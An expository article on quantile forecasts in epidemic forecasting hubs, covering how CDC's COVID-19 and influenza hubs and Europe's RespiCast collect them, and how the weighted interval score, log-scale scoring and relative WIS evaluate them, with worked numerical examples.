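# Quantile forecasts: how to score them, how to combine them, and what else a forecasting hub can collect

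## What a quantile forecast is and why hubs ask for it

A quantile forecast describes an uncertain future number by a short list of values, each paired with the probability that the outcome will not exceed it. A health agency that asks only for a best guess of next week's influenza hospital admissions won't learn how bad the week might plausibly be. A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over all the possible outcomes, and a list of quantiles is a compact way to record that distribution. Energy and retail forecasting competitions have used such lists, and since 2020 epidemic forecasting hubs have usually asked for them too. These hubs are projects that collect forecasts of the same quantities from many teams in one format, score them and combine them.

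### From a distribution to a short list

Suppose a team forecasts next week's hospital admissions in one state. Its predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible values of that number. Suppose this distribution is lognormal(4, 0.5), which means that the natural logarithm of admissions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. Admissions are whole numbers and the lognormal is continuous, but the difference hardly matters at this size. The distribution is skewed to the right, with its peak at about 42.5 admissions and its mean at 61.9, because a small chance of a very bad week pulls the mean up.

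The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the probability that the outcome Y is at most x:

F(x) = P(Y ≤ x)

Here F(100) is about 0.89, so the team sees roughly an 11% chance of more than 100 admissions. A quantile runs the same function backwards. One starts from a probability τ, the quantile level, and looks for the value that the outcome stays at or below with that probability. For this distribution the answer has a simple form,

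q(τ) = exp(4 + 0.5 z(τ)),

where z(τ) is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at the same level. At τ = 0.975, z is 1.96 and the quantile is exp(4.98), or about 145.5. Five levels give this list:

| Quantile level | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly admissions | 20.5 | 39.0 | 54.6 | 76.5 | 145.5 |

These five pairs are a complete quantile forecast. The middle value is the median. The values at two levels equally far from 0.5 are the ends of a central prediction interval, so the team gives a 50% chance to the range from 39.0 to 76.5 and a 95% chance to the range from 20.5 to 145.5. The quantiles also show that the distribution is skewed toward higher values, because the 95% interval extends 34 admissions below the median and 91 above it.

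Reducing the forecast to five numbers loses some information. The formula puts a 1% chance on more than 174.7 admissions, but nobody could work that out from the five numbers, which fix the probability above 145.5 at 2.5% but not how that probability is spread over higher values. The list also covers only this week in this state. If the team sends a second list for the week after, a hospital still can't tell from the two lists whether one bad week would probably follow another.

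### What a hub does with the submissions

Hubs collect forecasts every week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates one for COVID-19, whose files are in a public repository, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*. The instructions there set the deadline at 11 pm Eastern time each Wednesday, the day preliminary hospital data for the previous week come out. Teams forecast the week just past, the current week and the next three for the whole country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. They upload their files to GitHub, a platform for sharing code and data, where software checks the format and can accept a valid file from a registered team without human review.

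The files are plain tables. Many hubs now follow the hubverse, a shared set of data standards and software. The teaching session *Forecast ensembles* explains its three core columns, which hold the type of output, an identifier for the particular output and the value. The upper quartile of the example takes up one row, with "quantile" in the first column, 0.75 in the second and 76.5 in the third. Checks on such rows can be simple. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US and European COVID-19 hubs rejected negative counts and lists of quantiles whose values fell as the level rose. A forecast entered the combined forecast for a place only if it had every required quantile for all four weeks ahead.

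That combined forecast, the ensemble, is what most of the public sees. CDC currently forms its COVID-19 ensemble by taking the median of the teams' predictions, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. For influenza, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reported in mid-November that 36 groups had contributed 46 eligible forecasts that week. The ensemble forecast for national admissions in the week ending November 28 ranged from 8,300 to 34,400. The upper end was about four times the lower one, less than three weeks ahead, and a single best guess would have hidden that uncertainty.

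Once the outcome is known, the hub scores every forecast against it. Scores affect how teams write their forecasts, so a badly chosen rule can do damage. Suppose a hub counted only how often outcomes landed inside a team's 95% interval. The team in the example could replace its range of 20.5 to 145.5 with 0 to 10,000 and almost never miss. A proper scoring rule takes away the incentive to do this. Write S(F, y) for the penalty that forecast F receives when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, for a forecaster who believes F, no other report G has a lower expected penalty:

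E[S(F, Y)] ≤ E[S(G, Y)], where Y follows F.

It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Absolute error, for example, is a proper score for a median. If the team believes admissions follow a lognormal(4, 0.5) distribution and reports the median of that distribution, 54.6, it expects to miss by 23.7 admissions on average. If it raises the figure to 70, perhaps to look cautious, the expected miss grows to 26.8. The team therefore expects its best score when it reports the median it believes. The same is true over a season, because sums and averages of proper scores are also proper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*.

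### From bins to quantiles

CDC opened its influenza forecasting competition, now called FluSight, in the 2013-14 season. It asked academic teams to predict the timing, peak and intensity of the season, as well as activity one to four weeks ahead. For years the forecasts used bins instead of quantiles. The organisers divided the range of possible outcomes into fixed intervals, and each team gave a probability to every interval. Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich (2023) report in *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks* that a single forecast could have 131 bins between 0% and 13%. A separate dengue forecasting project also used bins.

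Bins suited influenza because the outcome was a percentage within a familiar range, and past seasons showed where it was likely to fall. Since every bin carried a probability, the organisers could also use the log score, which depends on the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Until the 2018/19 edition, however, FluSight used an improper variant that also gave credit for probability in neighbouring bins, to reward forecasts that were close enough for practical purposes. If a team believes that three adjacent bins have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the rule counts one bin on either side, an honest forecast gets credit for only 75% when an outer bin comes up. If the team instead claims to be certain of the middle bin, it gets full credit in all three cases. The rule therefore rewarded teams for overstating their confidence. Under the plain log score, a single outcome to which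 a team had given zero probability would make its average score minus infinity. FluSight therefore cut the score off at −10, but this makes the score improper too, as Bracher, Ray and their co-authors note.

When the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in March 2020, it had few of the conditions that had made bins workable. Nobody knew how high the counts would go, the places it covered ranged from single counties to the whole country, and the numbers in any one of them could change enormously within months. Bins ten admissions wide that stop at 1,000 would describe the example state tolerably well, with about 13 bins across its 95% interval. But a forecast of around three admissions for a rural county would put nearly all its probability in the first bin, and a national forecast would lie beyond the last. Separate bins for each place would have solved this in principle, but someone would have had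 to choose them, and revise them as the epidemic grew, while teams were already producing forecasts in a hurry. Bracher and colleagues give the varying range of outcomes and the time pressure as the reasons why a sensible binning scheme might not have been feasible.

The hub instead fixed the probabilities and let teams fill in the values. It chose 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, the nineteen from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. These levels give a median and eleven central prediction intervals, which cover 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, then 95% and 98%. The levels are closer together near the ends, where planners look for the bad cases, but 1% of the probability still lies beyond the outermost level on each side. For the example state, the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles would be 17.1 and 174.7.

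The full list applied to deaths, which the hub's ensemble covered from April 2020. When the hub added reported cases that July, it asked for only seven levels, the median and the endpoints of three intervals. The European hub, which followed in 2021, asked for 23 levels for both cases and deaths, so the two hubs' results on cases are based on very different numbers of levels. FluSight switched to quantiles in the 2021-22 season, when weekly hospital admissions became its only target, and its organisers adapted their *Data submission instructions* from those of the COVID-19 hub. The quantile format replaced the one that influenza forecasters had used since 2013, within two years of the COVID-19 hub adopting it under pressure.

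### The practical case for the format

The most important reason in 2020 was that quantiles don't need a fixed range, and that matters just as much now. If a national forecast were 100 times the example, its five quantiles would be 2,050, 3,900, 5,460, 7,650 and 14,550, and the file would need no new rows or rules. Quantiles shift with the forecast, whereas organisers have to set bins months earlier by guessing where detail will be useful.

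File size comes up just as often. Wadsworth and colleagues count the numbers that one forecast needs in each format. A lognormal curve takes three to five, a list of 23 quantiles takes 46 (counting both levels and values), and 131 bins take 262. Many simulation models produce random draws from the distribution, and a forecast in that format can take thousands or tens of thousands of numbers. A team that covers all 53 places and all five weeks in CDC's COVID-19 hub submits 265 forecasts at a time, which take up 6,095 rows with 23 quantiles each, 34,715 rows with 131 bins each, or 265,000 rows with a thousand draws each.

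By April 4, 2022, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's archive contained 85 million forecasts and took up more than 11.7 gigabytes. That is about 140 bytes each, so the count is probably of single rows, not whole quantile lists. An archive this size fits on a cheap memory stick. A quantile list is only about six times smaller than a list of bins. Smaller files help when teams exchange and check them every week, but the price of storage alone seems unlikely to decide the choice of format now.

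The tails provide a better argument for short lists of quantiles over small sets of draws. If a hub accepted 100 draws per forecast, it could expect only one above the 0.99 quantile, and the value of that draw would depend on chance. A team that runs its own model 10,000 times can expect about 100 draws above that quantile, so it can estimate the quantile much more steadily and send the hub a single number. *Forecast ensembles* describes hubs as hoping for something similar, a more reliable picture of the centre and tails that takes less storage.

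Asking for quantiles also keeps a hub open to most teams, because almost any method can produce them. A team with a formula for its forecast distribution evaluates it at the required levels, and a team with simulations sorts its results and reads off the values at the right positions. One model that ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, lists for its own hub finds the stretches of past data that most resemble the latest weeks, fits a lognormal distribution to what came next in each case and takes the quantiles from that. Some methods produce only quantiles. Quantile regression, a standard statistical technique, estimates the chosen quantiles directly, without a formula or a set of simulations, so a hub that required either would exclude it or force its users to improvise.

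Organisers in other fields have chosen quantiles for the same convenience. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition asked for all 99 percentiles from the 1st to the 99th. The M5 competition of 2020, on daily sales at the retailer Walmart, asked for nine quantiles. Newer general-purpose time-series models such as Chronos-2, which Amazon released in 2025, also output quantiles directly, and one of the European hub's teams already cites Chronos-2. *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a university course in which students forecast temperature, wind speed and the German stock index every week, at the five levels of the admissions example, and emailed in a small table with one line per forecast. Of the 18 students admitted, 17 kept going through the winter. They had a background in statistics and programming, so this doesn't prove that anyone could do it,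 but the format evidently wasn't what made the work hard.

### What the hubs require in the 2026-27 season

The US COVID-19 hub still requires quantile forecasts. CDC asks for at least 23 quantile values in each forecast of hospital admissions. The hub runs year-round, and as of spring 2026, teams must submit quantiles of admissions for every place and week they choose to cover. Forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19 are optional, as are simulated paths across weeks.

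FluSight's rules are looser but have much the same effect. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* made every target optional, but it named quantiles of weekly hospital admissions as the primary target and allowed simulated paths only in addition to them. It also required whole numbers, so the example team would have had to round its 54.6 to 55. FluSight has continued into 2026-27, and CDC still publishes its results as medians and prediction intervals. A third hub, the RSV Forecast Hub, covers respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in infants and older people. It says that all three US hubs require quantile forecasts of admissions over the same run of weeks, and CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) still used its submissions in November 2026. A team can therefore use one routine to produce quantiles for all three diseases.

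Europe's counterpart is RespiCast, which ECDC launched in November 2023 as a successor to its COVID-19 hub. It collects forecasts of influenza-like illness, acute respiratory infections and COVID-19, one to four weeks ahead. The documentation in European Modelling Hubs' *European Syndromic Indicators Forecasting Hub*, the part of RespiCast that covers the first two, describes weekly rounds through the winter and automatic checks that reject badly formatted files. ECDC presents the forecasts as prediction intervals, each of which is a pair of quantiles. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) assessed two winters of forecasts for 26 countries using the weighted interval score, which CDC also uses for its COVID-19 hub and which can be calculated from just the quantiles and the outcome.

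## Scoring a quantile forecast

The weighted interval score (WIS) compares a forecast's quantiles with the outcome and gives a single penalty in the units of the forecast, such as admissions. Lower scores are better. The WIS is the average of the penalties for each quantile.

### The penalty for one quantile

Suppose a team reports q as its quantile at level τ, and the outcome is y. The pinball loss, which *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) credits to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978, is

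L(τ, q, y) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

For the median, this score is half the absolute error. At level 0.975, each admission by which the outcome exceeds the reported value adds 0.975 to the score, 39 times as much as the 0.025 added for each admission by which it falls short. This imbalance is appropriate because the outcome should rarely exceed the 0.975 quantile.

If the team believes the distribution F, its expected loss and the slope of that loss are

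E[L(τ, q, Y)] = τ E[max(Y − q, 0)] + (1 − τ) E[max(q − Y, 0)]

d/dq E[L(τ, q, Y)] = −τ (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The slope is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is smallest at the quantile the hub asked for, where F(q) = τ. In the running example, the team's 0.975 quantile is 145.5. Raising it by one admission would add 0.025 to the team's loss with a probability of 97.5% and subtract 0.975 with a probability of 2.5%, so the expected loss would stay the same. The pinball loss is strictly proper for quantile forecasts, as *CRPS Learning* (2021) notes, provided that only one value satisfies F(q) = τ.

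### From single quantiles to the WIS

Epidemiologists are more used to intervals than to single quantiles, so Bracher and colleagues introduce the WIS through the interval score. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, this is

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) max(y − u, 0).

The first term penalizes width, and the other two penalize a miss. The penalty for a miss is larger when the team claimed more certainty: each admission by which the outcome falls outside a 50% interval adds 4 to the score, and each admission outside a 95% interval adds 40. Adding the same constant to the forecast and the outcome doesn't change the score, so a one-week-ahead forecast gets the same interval score whether a hub counts new deaths or the running total.

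The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, multiplied by 2/α. The ends, l and u, are the quantiles at α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome y lies between them, doubling their pinball losses gives α(y − l) and α(u − y), which add up to α(u − l). If y lies above u, the second doubled loss becomes (2 − α)(y − u), and the sum is α(u − l) + 2(y − u). Dividing by α gives the interval score in both cases, and the case below l works the same way.

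With K intervals and the median m, the WIS is a weighted sum of interval scores, and the usual weights turn it into a plain average over all n = 2K + 1 quantiles:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) IS(α)] / (K + ½) = (1/n) Σ 2 L(τ, q, y).

If a team submits only a median, the WIS equals the absolute error. Suppose now that the example state reports 120 admissions, a bad week but still inside the team's 95% interval:

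| Quantile level | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 20.5 | 39.0 | 54.6 | 76.5 | 145.5 |
| Outcome minus forecast | 99.5 | 81.0 | 65.4 | 43.5 | −25.5 |
| Doubled pinball loss | 5.0 | 40.5 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 1.3 |

The five losses average 35.5, which is the WIS. The 0.025 quantile is furthest from the outcome, but its loss is small because outcomes should nearly always lie above it. The 0.975 quantile is 25.5 above the outcome and has a loss of 1.3. If the outcome had been 171, which is 25.5 above that quantile, the loss would have been 49.7.

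### Width, overprediction and underprediction

Written in terms of intervals, the same score is the sum of three parts, for width, underprediction and overprediction. The widths of the two intervals, 125 and 37.5, contribute 5.0. The outcome lay above the median and the 50% interval, so underprediction adds 30.5 and overprediction adds zero. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) gives an equivalent split for full distributions, which helps to interpret the width part as the score the forecast would have received if the outcome had equalled the forecast median.

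The labels "overprediction" and "underprediction" are easy to swap. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the main assessment of death forecasts in the US COVID-19 hub, gives an example with a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. It calls the penalty underprediction, although the forecast was too high. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2026), a guide to software that several hubs have used, uses the labels correctly.

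Splitting the WIS into interval width and penalties for misses helps explain why one model beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead forecasts from the 2016-17 influenza season. KCDE's average WIS was 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA's was 0.35. The models' intervals were about equally wide, so the difference came almost entirely from the penalties.

A large underprediction part does not prove that a model is biased, as Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*. In the running example, even if the team's lognormal distribution is exactly right, the expected score includes 6.4 for underprediction and only 2.6 for overprediction, with 5.0 for width. The distribution has a long right tail, so outcomes above an interval tend to miss it by more than outcomes below it. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval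 forecasts* (2025) splits the average interval score differently, and one of its terms addresses bias more directly by measuring how far the intervals are from being reliable given the information they contain. However, that term is an average over many forecasts, while width and miss penalties can be calculated for a single one.

### The link to the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a full distribution. It measures the gap between the forecast's CDF and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

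CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Averaging the doubled pinball loss over every level from 0 to 1 gives the same number. To see why, take a quantile q(τ) below the outcome. Its doubled loss, 2τ(y − q(τ)), is what one gets by adding up 2τ over every x between q(τ) and y. Any particular x below y therefore receives a contribution from all levels between 0 and F(x), and the integral of 2τ over those levels is F(x)². An x above y receives 2(1 − τ) from all levels between F(x) and 1, which comes to (1 − F(x))². These are exactly the squared gaps in the CRPS, so

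CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ L(τ, q(τ), y) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The WIS replaces this integral with an average over the listed levels. The two are nearly equal when the levels are numerous and evenly spaced, but hubs' levels are not evenly spaced. In the standard list of 23, the six levels at 0.05 or below and 0.95 or above get 26% of the weight, although they represent only about 15% of the range from 0 to 1. The WIS therefore gives the tails somewhat more weight than the CRPS does.

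The WIS and CRPS of a single forecast can differ noticeably. With the outcome at 120, the example's full lognormal distribution has a CRPS of 44.7, but its WIS is 39.1 with 23 levels and 35.5 with five. The WIS is lower because the extra weight goes to outer quantiles, whose losses are small here. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) recommends weighting each level by the share of the probability range it represents. If each level's weight is half the distance between its neighbours, with 0 and 1 as the outermost neighbours, the five quantiles give a score of 42.2.

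Both versions are proper, as is any version with fixed non-negative weights. Equal weights are simpler, match published results and put some extra emphasis on the bad cases that planners worry about, so a hub with 23 levels has little reason to change. The correction is more useful with only five or seven levels. With either version, a WIS over seven levels isn't comparable with one over 23.

When every model has the same 23 levels, the uneven spacing hardly affects the ranking. Bracher and colleagues checked this with 26 models from the 2016-17 influenza season. They converted the binned forecasts to quantiles and averaged each model's scores over weeks, regions and one to four weeks ahead. The WIS and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly. Agreement with the log score was only mediocre, for reasons related to what the WIS misses, but the same three models came out best on every score. The outcomes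 were percentages in a familiar range, so the test is weaker evidence about a new epidemic. Still, the link between the WIS and the CRPS is mathematical, and there is no obvious reason it would fail for counts.

### Large places and late weeks dominate averages

The WIS is measured in admissions, so it grows with the number of admissions. Suppose each of 50 states has the example forecast and outcome, and the national forecast has quantiles and an outcome 100 times as large. Each state forecast scores 35.5 and the national forecast scores 3,548, which is two-thirds of the total across all 51. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* left national forecasts out of its overall averages for this reason. It also left out the territories, where many weeks had few or no deaths, because a team could have lowered its average just by covering them.

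Forecasts for later weeks also tend to score worse. In the same evaluation, a simple baseline that carried the latest number of deaths forward had an average WIS of 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead. An average over all four weeks therefore mostly reflects the later ones, and it's worth reporting each separately. (Scoring the weeks together, as one path, is a different problem.)

Bracher and colleagues defend giving large places more weight in the scores. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, whereas a percentage error would treat the two alike. This is convincing if the scores are meant to reflect how many people the errors affected, but less so if the aim is to find out which model forecasts best, because a few large states in a few bad weeks can decide the result.

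Such comparisons are hard to settle with significance tests because the scores aren't independent. A model that misjudges a new variant will probably score badly in many states in the same week. Bosse, Gruson and their co-authors suggest averaging all the scores from one forecast date before testing, which makes false alarms less likely.

### Scoring on a log scale

Taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring also reduces the influence of large numbers. The log of a quantile is the same quantile of the logged variable, so organisers can do this with the quantiles they already have. On this scale, the example state and the country 100 times its size both score about 0.42.

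Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue for log-scale scoring in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. A log-scale score approximates a relative error and also measures how well a model forecast the growth rate. Suppose a state has 100 admissions and they grow at a rate of 0.2 a week for three weeks, to 182. A team that expected a rate of 0.1 would have forecast 135 and missed by 47. A team that expected 0.3 would have forecast 246 and missed by 64. Both teams misjudged the growth rate by 0.1, so both miss by 0.3 on the log scale, even though the second team's error is larger on the ordinary scale.

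Scoring on the log scale can change how models rank. Bosse, Abbott and their co-authors rescored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries from March 2021 to December 2022. On the ordinary scale, a forecast with a median ten times higher had a WIS about seven to eight times higher. On the log scale that pattern almost disappeared, though scores were slightly higher for small numbers. The models mostly kept their order on single forecasts, but their average scores relative to each other changed considerably, because overshooting a peak mattered less and missing the start of a wave mattered more. The hub's ensemble came first on both scales.

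In US influenza forecasting, the choice of scale mattered much less. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found the same top five teams on both scales in both seasons. The full ranking was also the same on both scales in the first season, while in the second, changing the scale moved two teams ahead of a third.

The log scale works least well for small numbers. Zero has no logarithm, so organisers first add a constant to every forecast and outcome, and the choice of constant affects the result. Bosse, Abbott and their co-authors added 1. When they tried 0.001, the smallest countries received the most weight. A forecast interval that reaches zero can also become very wide on the log scale, which worsened the score of the European hub's baseline model.

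Taking logs of the data before scoring changes what teams are forecasting but keeps the score proper, whereas taking logs of the finished scores makes it improper. The second method rewards overconfidence, since in a simulation where the true spread was 1, a team would have got its best expected score by claiming a spread of 0.9.

Bosse, Abbott and their co-authors recommend the log scale as a complement to the ordinary one. That seems right, since the two are useful for different purposes. A hospital network needs errors measured in beds to work out how many beds short a forecast would have left it. The log scale will be more informative for a hub that wants to know which teams notice an epidemic growing while it is still small.

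### Relative WIS and missing submissions

Teams join late, skip weeks and leave out places, so their plain averages cover different forecasts. Suppose a season has equal numbers of quiet and busy weeks, and team A submits only in the quiet ones:

| | Average WIS, quiet weeks | Average WIS, busy weeks | Plain average | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Team A | 9 | none | 9 | 0.87 |
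| Team B | 8 | 35 | 21.5 | 0.74 |

By plain average team A looks far better, although team B beat it in every week they had in common. Relative WIS corrects for this in three steps, which Ray and colleagues set out in full. For each pair of models, organisers take the forecasts both submitted and divide one model's mean WIS by the other's. They then take the geometric mean of all the ratios for each model, including its ratio of 1 to itself:

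θ(a) = [R(a, 1) × R(a, 2) × … × R(a, M)]^(1/M),

where R(a, b) is the ratio of model a to model b and M is the number of models. Finally, they divide θ(a) by the baseline's θ. For team A the ratios are 0.9 to the baseline and 1.125 to team B, and the result is 0.87. Values below 1 are better than the baseline.

The US hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61 for deaths between April 2020 and October 2021, or 39% less error than the baseline. Of the 28 models in that evaluation, 18 scored below 1 and the worst scored 3.17.

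Relative WIS also makes different places easier to compare. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* used the plain WIS to follow accuracy over time and the relative WIS to compare locations. One drawback of relative WIS is that a team's result can change when another team enters or leaves. In the table, team A's direct ratio to the baseline is 0.90, but its relative WIS is 0.87 because of how team A and the baseline each did against team B. If nobody misses a forecast, the other models cancel out and the relative WIS is a plain ratio to the baseline.

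Relative scores also depend on the baseline. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a study of wastewater data and COVID-19 admissions in Virginia, used a standard time-series model as the baseline, so its relative scores aren't directly comparable with those of a hub whose baseline carries the last observation forward. Dividing by other models' scores also makes the measure technically improper, although Bosse, Abbott and their co-authors consider the practice largely unproblematic.

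If a team skips the weeks in which it expects to do badly compared with the others, its relative WIS will look too good, because no formula can recover the missing forecasts. Hubs limit this problem by requiring a minimum share of forecasts. The US evaluation included only models with eligible submissions in at least 60% of the 79 weeks. Bosse, Gruson and their co-authors advise comparing only sets of forecasts that are at least half complete.

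The US evaluation also ranked the models on each forecast, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. Ranks give large and small places equal influence, but they ignore how much better one model scored than another. The ensemble ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, but it came first less often than any other model.

### Adapting the score to a decision

A contextual version of the WIS would give more weight to whatever matters for a particular decision. A hospital planner might count the upper quantiles double, or give extra weight to states with few spare beds. A hub could do this with the forecasts it already has, but users would want different weights, and someone has to set them before the outcomes are known.

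Weights that depend on the outcome would reward teams for reporting quantiles they don't believe. Suppose a hub scored only weeks with more than 100 admissions, because those weeks strain hospitals. The team in the example would then do best to report the quantiles it expects if admissions exceed 100. Its median would rise from 54.6 to about 121, making the published forecast too high to be useful in an ordinary week. Evaluating only turning points in hindsight causes the same problem, because it favors models that constantly predict dramatic changes.

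In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and Rogers (2023) use each team's forecasts to divide a limited stock of medical resources among regions, and score the team by how much need would have gone unmet. For COVID-19 hospitalisations in the US, the resulting ranking could differ substantially from the WIS ranking. This is good evidence that the forecast with the lowest WIS isn't always the most useful for a given purpose. But the score applies to one kind of decision and depends on the size of the stock, so it would be hard to use as a hub's only score. It also requires more than the 23 quantiles that teams report. To minimise expected unmet need, each region that gets a share should receive an amount equal to its forecast quantile at a probability level common to all those regions, and that level will seldom be one of the 23.

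## What a score based on quantiles cannot see

Two teams that submit the same 23 values get the same WIS whatever happens, even if one of them thinks a catastrophic week is fifty times as likely as the other does. The WIS can also rank two forecasts in the opposite order to the log score, which depends on the probability each forecast gave to the outcome.

### Same quantiles, same score

Ray and colleagues take the 23 quantiles of a lognormal(4, 0.5) distribution, the one in the running example, and build two other distributions that share them. One has normal tails and the other has the much heavier tails of a Cauchy distribution. They fit each upper tail to the two highest quantiles, 145.5 and 174.7. Above 174.7 that gives these results:

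| Upper tail | Chance of more than 300 admissions | Log score if the outcome is 300 | Log score if the outcome is 500 | WIS if the outcome is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 20,000 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 411.8 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 3,100 | 11.7 | 16.2 | 411.8 |
| Cauchy | 1 in 360 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 411.8 |

The WIS is strictly proper for the list of quantiles but not for the distribution behind it. A team whose 23 quantiles are right expects no penalty for being wrong about the chance of 300 admissions. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* about the score for one quantile, since many distributions can share that quantile. Adding 22 more quantiles rules out some of these distributions but still leaves infinitely many.

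The formula also shows how the WIS behaves in the tail. If the outcome y is above every listed quantile, each doubled pinball loss is 2τ(y − q(τ)). Hubs' levels are symmetric around 0.5, so they average 0.5, and

WIS = (1/n) Σ 2τ (y − q(τ)) = y − (2/n) Σ τ q(τ).

In the example, the last term is 88.2, so the WIS is 211.8 for an outcome of 300 and 212.8 for 301. Above the top quantile, each additional admission adds exactly one to the score, however unlikely the team thought a count that high was.

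Collecting full distributions and scoring them with the CRPS would not help much. If the three distributions in the table differ only above 174.7, an outcome of 300 gives each a CRPS of about 221, with a difference of only 0.7 between the best and the worst. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) shows that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected CRPS arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution, even if the score gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) extends the result to all proper scoring rules.

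That includes the log score. Suppose a team mixes 0.1% of a Cauchy distribution into its forecast. The density everywhere is still at least 99.9% of what it was, so the log score can get worse by at most 0.001, even though the Cauchy part now determines the tail far enough out. The log score can severely penalize tails that are too thin, as the outcome of 500 shows, but it hardly penalizes tails that are slightly too heavy. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) casts doubt on whether proper scores are the right tool for judging tails.

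### When the log score and the WIS disagree

Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, F and G, for an outcome that turns out to be 190. Both are negative binomial distributions, a common choice for counts that vary widely:

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.95 quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Log score | 9.37 | 9.69 |
| WIS | 103.9 | 87.8 |

Both forecasts were poor, but F has the better log score because it gave the outcome of 190 a probability of about 1 in 11,700, compared with about 1 in 16,200 for G. G has the better WIS because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. The outcome is above every listed quantile of both forecasts, so G's WIS lead of 16.1 would be the same for any higher outcome. F's lead in log score would grow. For example, F gives 250 nearly seven times the probability that G does.

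Statisticians call the WIS sensitive to distance because a forecast scores better for putting probability near the outcome, even if it puts very little on the outcome itself. The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability or density at the outcome.

For a hospital planner, the WIS gives the useful ranking. If 190 beds are needed, a planner who prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have 128 beds with G and 118 with F. Both fall far short, but G's shortfall is ten beds smaller. A researcher who wants to know which model describes the epidemic better has more reason to use the log score, because the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the outcome supports one model over the other. Bracher and his co-authors also suggest the log score where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

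A score that is sensitive to distance can rank forecasts with two peaks oddly. Suppose team A isn't sure whether a new variant has arrived, so it spreads half its probability evenly over 40 to 50 admissions and half over 100 to 110. Team B moves both ranges up by 30, to 70 to 80 and 130 to 140. The outcome is 75. Team B gave half its probability to the range containing 75 and team A gave that range none, yet A gets the better CRPS, 14.2 against 15.4. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) uses a similar pair of forecasts to argue for local scores. Ranking A first makes sense if the aim is to have about as many beds as are needed, but not if it is to find out whose account of the epidemic was right.

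The disagreement also appears in real forecasts. In the comparison of 26 influenza models from 2016-17, FluOutlook_Mech and FluOutlook_MechAug did comparatively well on the WIS, the CRPS and absolute error, but had exceptionally poor log scores. Their forecasts were centred in about the right place but were too narrow, with tails that were too thin. They also did well on FluSight's old score, which gave credit for neighbouring bins. Across all the models, that score and the WIS agreed very closely, so the WIS may achieve much of what the organisers wanted from the old rule without rewarding overconfidence.

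### Why hubs accept this

Outcomes fall beyond the outermost quantiles often enough to matter. A perfectly calibrated team should expect one outcome in fifty to fall outside its 98% interval, which is about one a week across 50 states. In a full submission of 265 forecasts to CDC's COVID-19 hub, it should expect about five.

For these outcomes, a hub has no defensible way to calculate a log score from quantiles, even if it can fill in the density between them. In the table of tails, the same submission would score from 12.6 to 25.8 at an outcome of 500, depending on which tail the hub assumes, since the team never reported one. The hub can't leave such outcomes out, because they strongly affect the average log score. Asking for more extreme quantiles would only move the problem further out, and Bracher and his co-authors doubt that forecasters would be comfortable supplying them.

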